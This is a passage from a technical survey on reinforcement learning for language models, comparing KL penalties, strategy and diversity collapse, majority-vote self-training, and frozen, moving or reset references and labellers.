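|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

Across eight randomly generated references, training at $\beta = 0.02$ gave an average validity of 0.996 and an entropy of 0.23. The total variation distance from the filtered model (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. A direct search found other bigram policies that were much closer, with the best averaging 0.36.

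The penalised objective gives these closer policies lower scores because it weights validity more heavily than the KL penalty. Suppose for simplicity that the reference is uniform over the 27 sequences. At $\beta = 0.02$ the filtered model would score $1 - 0.02\ln 3 = 0.978$, but no bigram policy can match it. A policy that always writes 000 scores $1 - 0.02\ln 27 = 0.934$. In the experiment, the bigram policy closest to the filtered model in forward KL covered the valid sequences better, but did so by also producing many invalid ones. Only 43% of its outputs were valid, so it could not score above 0.43.

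This mismatch between the policy and its target can't account for all of the concentration on one sequence, although the paper gives it as the cause. A bigram policy that is always valid can produce three sequences, one for each middle token. With a uniform reference, three sequences score $1 - 0.02\ln 9 = 0.956$, compared with 0.934 for one. The true optimum at small $\beta$ therefore keeps three, and gradient ascent did not reach it. For the model in the table, 000, 111 and 222 together make up about 51% of the filtered model, so the optimum would be at a distance of at most about 0.49, but training ended at 0.67.

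Another test in the same paper suggests that the optimizer also contributes to collapse. The policy could see all the earlier tokens, so it could represent the filtered model exactly, but training from the reference with a small $\beta$ still put almost all its probability on one sequence. Early in training, the pull toward validity was so strong that the policy concentrated before it could spread out. Starting from a policy trained with a larger $\beta$ greatly reduced the problem, so a developer who wants a small final $\beta$ may do better to lower it in stages.

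The paper also suggests choosing $\beta$ by the share of correct answers it should produce. If the reference is right with probability $q$ and the target is $\mu$, then

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \ln\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

For a target of 90%, $\beta$ is 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Both values are far above 0.02. They apply to rewards of 0 and 1 before any rescaling by the training code, and they assume a policy that can represent the optimum, which the bigram model could not.

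### Penalised runs that lost their strategies

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report a more damaging loss in full-sized language models. They trained Qwen and Phi models with verifiable rewards, using GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO. They also ran GRPO with either a KL penalty or a Jensen-Shannon penalty, which averages the KL divergences of the policy and the reference from the midpoint between them. On AIME 2026, a high-school mathematics competition, accuracy rose for a while under every method and then fell abruptly.

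Huang and colleagues call this drop collapse, but the outputs no longer satisfy the objective, because they are wrong according to an answer key. In their explanation, the policy first concentrates on a single strategy and then can't sustain its accuracy.

They define a strategy by how responses affect each other in training. Let $U_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of response $i$ with respect to the model's weights. A small update on response $j$, with learning rate $\eta$ and reward signal $A_j$, changes the log-probability of response $i$ by about

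$$\eta A_j\, U_i \cdot U_j$$

If the dot product is positive, reinforcing one response also reinforces the other. Responses belong to the same strategy when their dot products with each other are positive and their dot products with all the other sampled responses are nearly equal. When Huang and colleagues grouped correct solutions to mathematics problems this way, the groups largely matched the solution methods that another language model identified.

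Their first theorem states that GRPO, DAPO and GSPO concentrate nearly all the probability for a question on one strategy while accuracy remains above zero and below 100%. Strategies gain probability at different rates even when their answers are equally correct, because updates on many questions reinforce a general method and updates on only a few reinforce a specialised one. This difference acts like an unintended extra reward for the general method.

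A later theorem adds a penalty toward a fixed reference. If the ratio of this effective reward gap to $\beta$ is large enough, the best policy puts almost all its probability on one strategy, whether the penalty is reverse KL, forward KL or Jensen-Shannon. The ratio needed differs greatly between the three. The table solves their equations for four strategies that are equally likely under the reference, when one has an effective reward 1 higher than the others:

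| Penalty | $\beta$ at which the best strategy reaches 99% | Share left for the other three at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.013 | 7.3% |
| Reverse KL | 0.18 | 0.014% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.49 | about one response in a billion |

The order follows from the penalty for dropping the other three strategies completely. This penalty is infinite under forward KL and $\beta\ln 4$, or $1.39\beta$, under reverse KL. The Jensen-Shannon penalty can never exceed $0.69\beta$.

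*The Choice of Divergence*, a 2025 paper by Long Li, Zhijian Zhou and colleagues, found that forward KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties preserved diversity better than reverse KL. Its forward KL result agrees with the table, but its Jensen-Shannon result does not. This may be because the same $\beta$ makes some penalties stronger than others, so a fair comparison has to match the runs on accuracy rather than on $\beta$.

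### Gaps in the explanation

The theorem about penalties correctly describes the optimum, but it doesn't establish why the penalised runs failed. Huang and colleagues did not measure the effective reward gap in those runs or list the weight of either penalty among their training settings, so the ratio might have been far above the threshold or below it. If the code used GRPO's usual estimator, the run labelled KL in effect had a forward-KL penalty, for which the threshold is much higher.

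The argument that keeping only one strategy lowers accuracy is weaker still. It relies on a theorem that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to reach a given accuracy, and the proof counts strategies separately for each question. If each of 500 questions starts with four equally likely strategies, the model needs about 185 strategies in total to reach 80% accuracy. A model that keeps only one strategy per question still has 500, which is more than the theorem requires. This makes sense because one correct method is enough to answer a question.

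Huang and colleagues' first theorem implies that one strategy takes almost all the probability within a number of steps equal to the length of a response. In a second part of the proof, they estimate that the policy's probabilities change by at most about 1% over the same period. They conclude from this conflict that a model can't keep training without losing accuracy, but it might only mean that one of the two estimates of how fast the policy changes is wrong.

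Their results include an exception, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four choices each. Correct answers to different questions often coincide, so the theorem doesn't apply, and Huang and colleagues accept that a policy can concentrate on one strategy on such questions without losing accuracy. They also cite *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which links the loss of diversity to continued training on problems the model has mastered. If this is right, stopping training on those problems may protect diversity with less compute.

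The experiments support the narrower claim that accuracy broke down across model families, both with and without penalties, and that the breakdown came with a loss of distinct methods.

### A warning index and a remedy

Comparing full gradients during training would take too much memory, so Huang and colleagues use the gradient $v_i$ of each response's log-probability with respect to the network's final scores for the possible tokens. For $G$ responses to the same question, their Mirrored Entanglement Index is

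$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\left\|\sum_i v_i\right\|^2}{\sum_i \|v_i\|^2}$$

The index is 1 when the gradients are unrelated and $G$ when they are identical. For example, two gradients of length 1 give an index of 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point the same way. The alarm threshold of 1.013 is three standard deviations above the normal level, as measured on models before reinforcement learning. In the GRPO run shown, the index crossed this threshold early and rose sharply just before accuracy fell.

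A rise in the index is better evidence that a policy has lost strategies than the absence of a rise is that it has kept them. The proof shows that if these gradients become alike, so do the full gradients that define a strategy. It doesn't show the reverse, so a policy might lose strategies without triggering the alarm. Accuracy also won't necessarily suffer after an alarm, since a policy that has settled on one good method would trigger it too.

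In the proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, another language model writes four hints for each question before training. Each hint briefly describes a possible method, without calculations or answers. The policy then produces a separate group of responses for each hint. At test time there are no prepared hints, and the policy proposes a method itself.

The second part is a term that balances the methods. For each method, the code averages the log-probability of the correct responses under the policy and subtracts the same average under a frozen copy of the starting model to measure how much the method has grown. A softmax turns the four growth figures into shares, and the term penalises shares that differ from 25%. If one method has grown by 2 nats and the others not at all, its share is 71% and theirs are just under 10% each, so the term pushes the first down and the others up. If all four grow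 by 2 nats, the term is zero. The frozen copy is therefore a baseline for comparing methods and does not hold the policy back when all of them improve equally.

These are the accuracies for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems:

| Method | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% | 38.9% |
| GRPO with KL | 43.3% | 40.0% | 82.2% | 42.3% |
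| GRPO with Jensen-Shannon | 40.0% | 43.3% | 81.8% | 44.8% |
| GRPO with hints only | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% | 37.8% |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7% | 48.3% | 86.8% | 47.9% |

The hints alone did not help, so the balancing term is essential. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so Mesh Learning's 13-point lead on AIME 2026 amounts to about four of them. Its lead over baselines using the same model was larger when the models had many attempts, reaching 32.6 points at pass@128 on that test. Mesh Learning also beat GRPO and DAPO with a Phi model and on programming problems.

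Huang and colleagues prove that the balancing term keeps every represented method above zero probability if a stable state with all of them exists, though they don't claim that one always does. Like the full-support guarantee of Juneja and colleagues, this one still allows negligible probabilities, so the measured results are a better argument for their approach.

### Where the penalty helps

In simpler settings, a KL penalty does preserve alternatives. Nicolicioiu and colleagues set up a choice among 100 actions in which two separate groups earned the same reward and the starting policy slightly favoured one group. With every positive penalty they tested, the policy trained with GRPO covered both groups, as the formula for equal rewards predicts.

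The comparison method was self-distillation, which applies the target-network idea to a language model. The target network, or teacher, is a moving average of the policy and is given a correct response sampled from the policy. The policy then learns to match the teacher's probabilities, with a stop-gradient on the teacher. In the test with 100 actions, this method settled on one group at every strength of the KL penalty. The group that was already more probable produced more of the sampled responses, so the teacher gave it still more probability.

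The difference appears even in the optimum for a fixed teacher. Suppose one correct response is twice as likely as another under the reference, and the examples shown to the teacher raise the likelier response's log-probability by an average of 1 nat more than the other's. If training instead uses a reward of 1 for each response, the ratio stays at 2. With self-distillation, it becomes $2e^{1/(1+\beta)}$, which is 5.4 at $\beta = 0$ and 3.3 at $\beta = 1$. When the teacher changes along with the policy, as it did in the experiment, the imbalance can grow from one round to the next.

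Nicolicioiu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs. Each path passed through things of one kind, such as birds or fruits, so they could count how many kinds a model's answers used. Every method had a KL penalty toward the reference. Self-distillation used the fewest kinds of path and failed completely on a test that blocked some of the usual paths. GRPO did better, but its variety was still fairly low until they added a reward for using different paths. Combining a KL penalty with a moving-average target therefore didn't keep the policy diverse, and the penalty helped less in a real network than in the small example.

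### The price in correct answers

A penalty strong enough to preserve diversity also preserves mistakes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the reference is ever wrong, the best policy under an ordinary KL penalty is wrong too, for any $\beta$ above zero. When the reference is right with probability $q$, the optimal probabilities of a correct answer are

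$$Z_{\text{reverse}} = \frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-q+q\,e^{1/\beta}}, \qquad Z_{\text{forward}} = \frac{1-\beta+\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+4\beta q}}{2}$$

For a reference that is right half the time, this gives:

| $\beta$ | Correct under reverse KL | Correct under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 80.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 95.2% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 99.5% |

Forward KL heavily penalizes abandoning an answer, whether that answer is a common error or a rare correct method. At $\beta = 0.1$ it loses nearly five percentage points of accuracy, while reverse KL loses almost none. Under both penalties, the correct answers keep the proportions they had under the reference, so in theory the stronger penalty doesn't make them more diverse. Any benefit must come from effects the ideal calculation omits, such as small differences in reward or an optimizer that concentrates too early.

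The same paper proposes CoKL, a forward-KL penalty that measures the policy's distance from the reference restricted to correct answers. It doesn't penalise a policy for moving probability from wrong answers to right ones. In a small test with several correct actions for each input, policies trained with CoKL covered more of the correct actions than those trained with entropy bonuses or ordinary KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties, when all were right about 96% of the time.

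They also trained language models on mathematics and then on general chat, and measured how much of their mathematics skill remained. A score of 100 matches performance before chat training, and 0 matches performance after chat training without a penalty. Qwen3-1.7B scored 26 with ordinary reverse KL, 73 with ordinary forward KL and 75 with CoKL, and made similar progress on chat with all three. Qwen3-4B lost more mathematics skill with ordinary reverse KL than with no penalty. Keeping an earlier skill differs from keeping several methods for one question, but both depend on the policy retaining abilities it already had.

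CoKL depends on accurate labels of which answers are correct. If a majority vote replaced the answer key and settled on "7", CoKL would treat "7" as correct and apply no penalty for moving all the probability to it. An ordinary KL penalty would still penalize that move. Penalizing such moves lowers accuracy when the reward is reliable, but it also discourages a constant answer when the model supplies its own labels.

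## Choosing what to freeze when the model supplies its own labels

When a language model trains on its own majority votes, the reward changes with the policy, much as BYOL's targets change with the trained network. A developer can freeze or slow down the reference policy in the KL penalty, the labeller that produces the votes, or both. Runs with a small KL penalty have still collapsed, while runs with a frozen or slow-moving labeller have stayed stable for as long as researchers trained them.

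### One step of majority-vote training

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Self-Rewarded Training. The policy generates 32 responses to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Responses that give this answer earn a reward of 1, and others earn 0.

If 14 responses answer "12", 10 answer "15", and the other eight all give different answers, the label is "12". The update for each response depends on its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the other 31. A response that says "12" has an advantage of $1 - 13/31 \approx 0.58$, and every other response has $-14/31 \approx -0.45$. The update makes "12" more likely, even if the correct answer is "15".

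The method can work because a majority vote is often more accurate than a single response. If a question has two possible answers and the policy is right 60% of the time, a vote over 32 responses is right about 87% of the time. If the policy is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 13% of the time, and using 64 responses lowers its accuracy to 5%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger samples made the labels less variable and training steadier, but no sample size can correct an answer that the model wrongly prefers.

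If the policy answers "7" to every question, all 32 responses agree and each earns a reward of 1. Every advantage is then $1 - 31/31 = 0$, so the reward provides no gradient to undo the collapse. Only the KL penalty could do that, but it is too weak when $\beta$ is small, as calculated earlier. The code treats the label as a constant in the update, but this doesn't prevent collapse, just as a stop-gradient alone didn't prevent it in SimSiam.

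### How an early lead becomes permanent

An answer that is slightly ahead wins more than its share of the votes. With two possible answers and eight responses per vote, an answer with a probability of 55% wins 61% of the votes. Each win raises its probability, and it wins 87% of the votes at 70% and almost never loses at 90%.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out how likely each answer is to win. Let $g$ be the initial gap between the two leading answers, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and let $\eta$ be the effective step size. If each answer has its own independent score, then for small steps

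$$P(\text{second answer wins}) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\bar\sigma$ measures the noise that builds up from random variation in the votes. In one of their examples, with $\eta = 0.02$, the second answer wins 30% of the time. According to the formula, it would win about 15% of the time at a quarter of that step size and about 40% at four times that step size. Smaller steps make the outcome depend less on luck, but they favour the answer that was ahead at the start, whether or not it is correct.

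In a real network, all the answers share weights, so an update to one also changes the scores of the others. When training lowers the probability of the unlikely answers, it can also lower the score of one of the two leading answers. Hwang and colleagues measured these links before training, on 500 multiple-choice questions for each of three models, and used them to predict which answer would win on each question. Their predictions were more accurate than those of a simple statistical model fitted to the results afterwards.

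Once an answer reached a probability of 95%, it stayed ahead. Hwang and colleagues kept some sets of questions in training for 300 steps, and the leading answer did not later change on any of the 1,792 questions that had settled. Before that point, training can still correct a mistake. For one model, the leading answer was wrong and the second was right on 113 of the 500 questions.

A model that locks in a different answer for each question has not collapsed, but because the questions share weights, training on one can affect the answers to others. When Hwang and colleagues trained 64 questions together, the answer that led at the start won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when they trained the same questions separately. Questions that settled early kept pushing the others toward the same answer letters. This could plausibly end with the model giving the same answer to every question, although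 the experiments didn't follow the process that far. They also used single-letter answers and no KL penalty.

When nearly all the initial votes are wrong, training can fail completely. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2025, which were too hard for it. The share of responses that gave the most common answer rose to nearly 1, while accuracy fell to zero.

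### Collapse in Self-Rewarded Training

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. At first, accuracy on three separate mathematics tests rose about as fast as in a run that used correct answers as labels. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly twice the starting model's accuracy, then fell sharply while the training reward and the KL divergence both jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered every prompt with a string of incoherent text followed by the same boxed "1".

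Each step used 16 questions, so one pass through the data took almost 1,100 steps. The decline began when the model had seen only about a third to a half of the problems, once each, so it can't have locked in a wrong answer to each problem separately. It must have learned something that produces agreement on new problems, as giving the same answer to every problem does.

The incoherent text was highly random, so a developer who watched only for falling token entropy would have missed the collapse. The jump in KL divergence was a better warning. But a model can collapse this far from its starting point and still gain reward after the KL penalty is subtracted. At $\beta = 0.001$, a correctly implemented penalty cancels a reward gain of 0.5 only when the divergence over a whole response reaches 500 nats.

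Shafayat and colleagues also subtracted the K3 estimate of the divergence from the reward, where its gradient can point away from the reference. Suppose the reference gives a constant answer a probability of 0.001. The penalty pushes the policy's probability of that answer down while it is below about 89%, but pushes it up once it is higher. At $\beta = 0.001$ the effect is small in either direction. A tiny, poorly placed penalty didn't prevent collapse in this run, but we can't tell from it whether a stronger penalty with the right gradient would have.

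Other models and subjects show a similar pattern. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for about 500 steps of majority-vote training and then converged toward a single output. Only models with extra mathematical pretraining improved without collapsing. A Llama model that had failed with majority votes improved after Rahman and colleagues first trained it on worked examples with explicit reasoning. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports early success followed by collapse. Training with *RESTRAIN* (2025) collapsed quickly when its developers removed the weights it gives to different pseudo-labels.

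The choice of questions affects how soon collapse occurs. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of the DAPO problems, judging difficulty either by how often the starting model was right or by how often its responses agreed. Training on these problems didn't collapse in three passes through the data. The training reward soon levelled off at about 0.9, so switching to a constant answer could raise it by only 0.1. If the switch adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence, as in the earlier example, a $\beta$ of about 0.014 would cancel this gain, compared with 0.07 for a gain of 0.5.

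Small datasets can also be safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model settled on one response for nearly every problem but remained accurate. They suggest that once the votes on a small set are unanimous, the advantages fall to zero and training stops by itself. A large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the responses still disagree, so the model can always gain more reward from a rule that works for all of them. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* also found that small datasets prevent collapse.

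### The same training with frozen labels

In a second run, Shafayat and colleagues sampled the starting model's responses to each problem before training, stored the most common answer, and then rewarded the policy for matching it. Training was much more stable than when the policy's own most common answer was the label, and the policy reached about the same accuracy.

The two runs by Shafayat and colleagues are the most useful comparison for deciding what to freeze. Both began with the same model, and they report no change to the reference policy or the KL coefficient. The main difference was the labeller, and the only run that collapsed was the one whose labeller changed along with the policy.

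Stored labels protect a run from collapse by lowering the reward for a constant answer. If the starting model's majority answer is "7" on 2% of the questions, a policy that always outputs "7" gets an average reward of 0.02, compared with 1 for a policy that matches every label. This protection comes from the objective, as in SALT, so it doesn't depend on the size of the KL penalty.

The protection is weaker when one label is common. If 70% of the stored labels for a set of yes-or-no questions are "yes", a policy that always outputs "yes" earns an average reward of 0.7. It scores lower than a policy that matches every label, but it may be much easier to learn.

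Frozen labels also preserve mistakes. When the starting model usually gets a question wrong, its stored label is probably wrong too, and each later pass through the data rewards the same wrong answer. If the policy learns from other questions how to solve this one, the frozen label marks its correct answer as wrong. One remedy is to obtain some correct labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that replacing carefully chosen wrong votes with correct answers substantially reduced collapse.

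### A labeller that slowly follows the policy

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried to keep the labels improving without letting the policy vote for itself. Their method, Co-rewarding-II, borrows its labeller from BYOL. At each step:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a question.
2. The labeller's weights move slightly toward the policy's weights, through a moving average.
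3. The labeller writes eight responses of its own, and their most common answer becomes the label.
4. The policy earns a reward of 1 for each of its responses that matches the label.

The coefficient $m$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the labeller changes quickly at first and hardly at all by the end. In a run of 320 steps, the original weights' share of the labeller falls to about 40% after 100 steps and about 20% by the end. Three-quarters of the final labeller comes from the original weights and the first half of the run combined.

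To avoid keeping a third model in memory, Zhang and colleagues use the same copy as the labeller and as the reference policy in the KL penalty. However, the labeller has to write extra responses, and the reference changes whenever the labeller does.

They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,100 problems, with four sources of labels. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and the other three tests contain competition problems:

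| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving labeller | 94.0% | 80.6% | 54.4% | 16.4% |
| Frozen labeller | 88.4% | 78.0% | 51.7% | 15.9% |
| The policy's own votes | 91.7% | 78.6% | 50.0% | 11.3% |
| Correct answers | 87.2% | 86.6% | 61.8% | 24.6% |

The GSM8K scores are a poor guide to label quality, because training on correct answers produced the lowest score. The starting model scored only 27.8% on that test, so much of the gain probably came from presenting answers in the expected form. On the three harder tests, training on correct answers gave the highest scores by a clear margin, and the moving labeller came second. The frozen labeller did slightly better than the policy's own votes on AMC and AIME 2024 and slightly worse on MATH-500.

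Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 78.6% on GSM8K with a moving labeller, 76.7% with a frozen one and 71.0% with its own votes. The moving labeller beat the frozen one for both models, though usually by only a few points.

### Which runs collapsed

The scores for the policy's own votes make a separate labeller look less valuable than it is, because at least some of them were measured before the collapse. Zhang and colleagues confirm this for Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k. Their main comparison uses its GSM8K score from before the collapse, 64.1%, which fell to 4.9% afterwards. Its MATH-500 score fell from 73.4% to 2.8%.

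The same collapse barely affected tests that don't use a boxed final answer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many subjects, the 4-billion-parameter model went from 51.1% to 50.2%. In a sample from the own-vote run, the reasoning correctly reduced a problem to the fraction 109/33, whose numerator and denominator add up to 142, but the model then gave the final answer as 0. A developer who read only the reasoning would miss the problem. This kind of collapse can incur a much smaller KL penalty than the incoherent text in Self-Rewarded Training, because the response can stay close to what the reference would write until the last few tokens.

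All these runs had a small KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues list a coefficient of 0.001 for Co-rewarding-II and 0.005 for another of their methods, Co-rewarding-I, and say they trained the baselines under the same setup. Training on the policy's own votes therefore led to collapse despite a penalty of this size.

Co-rewarding-I labels each question by having the current policy vote on the answer to a reworded version. A policy that answers "7" to both versions still earns full reward, so the rewording doesn't remove the collapsed solution. Training was stable on the MATH dataset but collapsed on DAPO-14k, even at the higher KL coefficient of 0.005.

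No published study seems to have varied only $\beta$ under a consistency reward. The runs here cover only coefficients from 0.001 to 0.005, far below the 0.07 in the earlier example. A useful test would include values from 0.001 to at least 0.2, with a penalty whose gradient is correct. It would also need to report accuracy, since a penalty strong enough to stop collapse might also stop most of the learning.

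Zhang and colleagues report no collapse with the frozen labeller. The accuracy of its labels stayed nearly flat, at about 25% for Qwen3-4B-Base, but this is weak evidence because a frozen model's votes would hardly change anyway. The accuracy of the trained policies is better evidence, since it was far above that of a collapsed model. If those scores come from the best checkpoint, however, accuracy may have declined later in training.

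The comparison between a moving and a frozen labeller is also limited because one copy of the model served as both labeller and KL reference, so freezing the labeller seems to have frozen the reference too. The moving version may have scored higher partly because its KL penalty allowed more change. This effect was probably small at a coefficient of 0.001. Better labels are the more likely explanation, since the accuracy of the moving labeller's votes rose steadily during training.

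### Why wrong votes can still help

Training often doesn't make a model worse even when the labeller is wrong on three-quarters of the questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why. Each step adds up the gradients from many questions, which all share the same weights. At practical batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label matters mainly if its effect points in the same direction as the effects of the other wrong labels.

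Suppose each question's gradient has a useful part of length 0.15 that points the same way for every question, and a part of length 1 whose direction is unrelated from one question to the next. Over 256 questions, the useful parts add up to a length of $256 \times 0.15 \approx 38$, while the unrelated parts mostly cancel, leaving a sum of length about $\sqrt{256} = 16$. Two such gradients have an average cosine of about 0.022, the value that Wilson and colleagues measured for questions with correct labels and a correct majority in Qwen3-4B-Base.

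The errors from wrong votes were far less aligned, with average cosines of 0.0004 or less at the start of training. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the analysed questions, but the combined update from the votes still made correct responses more likely on 82% of them.

To test the explanation, Wilson and colleagues corrupted correct rewards for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When they flipped up to 30% of the rewards at random, the expected update kept its direction. They then flipped the same proportions by a single rule, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. At 20%, the cosine between the corrupted and the correct update fell to 0.29, and at about 30% it was slightly negative.

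The result helps explain why majority-vote training can begin well and still collapse. Early in training, the wrong votes on different questions are different mistakes, so they largely cancel. A policy that drifts toward answering "7" makes the same mistake on every question, so the errors add up, just as the useful signal does. Wilson and colleagues didn't study collapse, and their runs lasted only 26 steps, but they found that errors from successive steps accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would.

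Cancellation also doesn't make majority votes as good as correct answers as training labels. On MATH-500, 20 steps of training on majority votes raised the accuracy of a vote over 64 responses from 74.7% to 77.2%, while 20 steps of training on correct answers raised it to 84.5%.

To compare frozen labels with current ones, Wilson and colleagues also relabelled the policy's responses at step 20 of the majority-vote run with the starting model's majority answers. These frozen labels were correct almost as often as the current policy's (33% of questions against 35%). But they produced only 63% of the useful update, compared with 98% for the current labels, and slightly more of the update pointed in other directions.

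Most of this loss comes from smaller updates, so frozen labels would act rather like a lower learning rate. Common optimizers rescale their updates and could make up much of the difference. The measurement used responses from a model trained on its own votes, and a model trained on frozen labels from the start might respond differently. The result is still a reason to let the labeller improve, because a frozen labeller's labels can become less useful even when they are about as accurate.

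### How far the labeller resembles a target network

The labeller is the counterpart of BYOL's target network, rather than the reference policy. Taking labels from the current policy corresponds to $m = 0$, and taking them from the starting model corresponds to $m = 1$. Co-rewarding-II uses a value of $m$ between 0 and 1.

| | KL penalty only | Frozen labeller | Moving labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
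| Model that votes | current policy | starting model | moving average of the policy |
| Reward for always answering "7" | 1, less the penalty | share of stored labels that are "7" | low at first, but 1 if the labeller collapses too |
| Protection | objective-based, if $\beta$ is large enough | objective-based | dynamics-based |
| Result | collapse at small $\beta$ (Shafayat and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues) | stable (Shafayat and colleagues); no collapse reported (Zhang and colleagues) | stable (Zhang and colleagues) |
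| Main weakness | a small penalty costs too little | errors stay in the labels | the labeller can follow the policy into collapse |

The stable runs, which used a frozen or moving labeller, also had a small KL penalty, but so did the runs that collapsed. The penalty alone is therefore unlikely to have prevented collapse.

A moving labeller most resembles BYOL's target network and has the same weakness. If both the policy and the labeller always answer "7", every label is "7" and the policy earns full reward. If the policy keeps drifting toward this outcome, a moving average only delays it. At $m = 0.99$, the labeller takes 69 steps to close half the gap to a policy that has stopped moving. At $m = 0.9999$, it takes about 6,900 steps, more than 20 times the length of Zhang and colleagues' runs on DAPO-14k.

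The rising coefficient may explain part of their success. The labeller followed the policy early on, while the votes were improving, and was nearly frozen later. But it had already changed substantially in the first 100 steps, so the run was not equivalent to training with frozen labels. Zhang and colleagues compared this schedule only with a frozen copy, and there is no sweep like BYOL's sweep of $m$ to help a developer choose how quickly the labeller should follow the policy.

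BYOL also needs a predictor, and its moving average failed without one. Majority-vote training has no predictor, so the theory of BYOL doesn't explain why a moving labeller works here. Voting may add some stability, because small changes in the labeller's probabilities rarely change which answer comes first, whereas BYOL's target vectors shift with every update. Any such benefit is smallest when two answers are nearly tied, and these are the same questions on which chance decides the winner in Hwang and colleagues' experiments.

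A frozen language model is a much better source of targets than the random network that BYOL's developers froze, because it already gives informative answers, as SALT's pretrained teacher does. Freezing it limits the quality of the labels more than the quality of the policy, since the policy can learn a method from the correct labels and apply it to other questions. In Wilson and colleagues' run with current votes, the majority answer was initially wrong on 66 hard test problems. After 20 steps, it was correct on 13 of them, although the model had never trained on these problems.

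Stored labels from the starting model are the safer first choice for a run that must not collapse. They take only one round of voting before training, and a developer can check in advance how much reward any constant answer would earn. A moving labeller makes sense when the stored labels are wrong too often and the developer can keep checking the run. The developer can check for collapse directly, without correct answers, by tracking how many of a fixed set of varied questions receive the same label. If that share rises, the developer can stop updating the labeller before its votes all become the same.

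A small set of correct answers gives a more reliable check. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems and found that accuracy on them peaked at almost the same step as accuracy on the other tests. Stopping training at that peak kept most of the gain, even when the policy supplied its own labels.

The labeller and the reference can also be separate copies of the model. A developer could update the labeller during training but still measure the KL penalty against the original model, so that the penalty for a constant answer doesn't shrink as the labels improve. This would take more memory than Co-rewarding-II, and the experiments here didn't include it.

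## Choosing whether the reference stays fixed, is reset, moves or is dropped

A developer who uses a KL penalty can keep the starting model as the reference, replace it from time to time, let it follow the policy as a moving average, or drop the penalty. A fixed reference limits how far the policy moves, while a moving one limits how fast it moves. Moving and reset references have done well in experiments, but the rewards in those experiments did not depend on the policy's own votes. When a model supplies its own labels, a moving reference reduces the KL penalty for collapsing.

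### Four procedures

A fixed reference stays the same throughout the run, so the formula for the best policy shows in advance what a given $\beta$ permits. But useful changes also add to the divergence. For example, a model that learns to check its work writes text that the starting model rarely would, which increases the penalty.

A periodic reset replaces the reference with the current policy. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) did this at NVIDIA while training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. When validation scores fell or plateaued, they copied a recent version of the policy into the reference and reset the optimizer state. The measured divergence then restarted near zero. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes the same procedure under the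 name ProRL. It says that training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence comes to dominate the objective.

A moving reference moves gradually toward the policy, using the same update rule as BYOL's target network. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, applied it to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on stored pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. They called the result TR-DPO and also tested resetting the reference at fixed intervals. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, used a moving reference with a learned reward model. Zhang and Ba later used one with verifiable rewards. They point out that it needs no more memory than an ordinary KL penalty, which already requires a stored reference.

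Elastic Reset, a 2023 method by Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues, also keeps a moving average of the policy, but it periodically resets the policy to that average rather than using the average as the reference.

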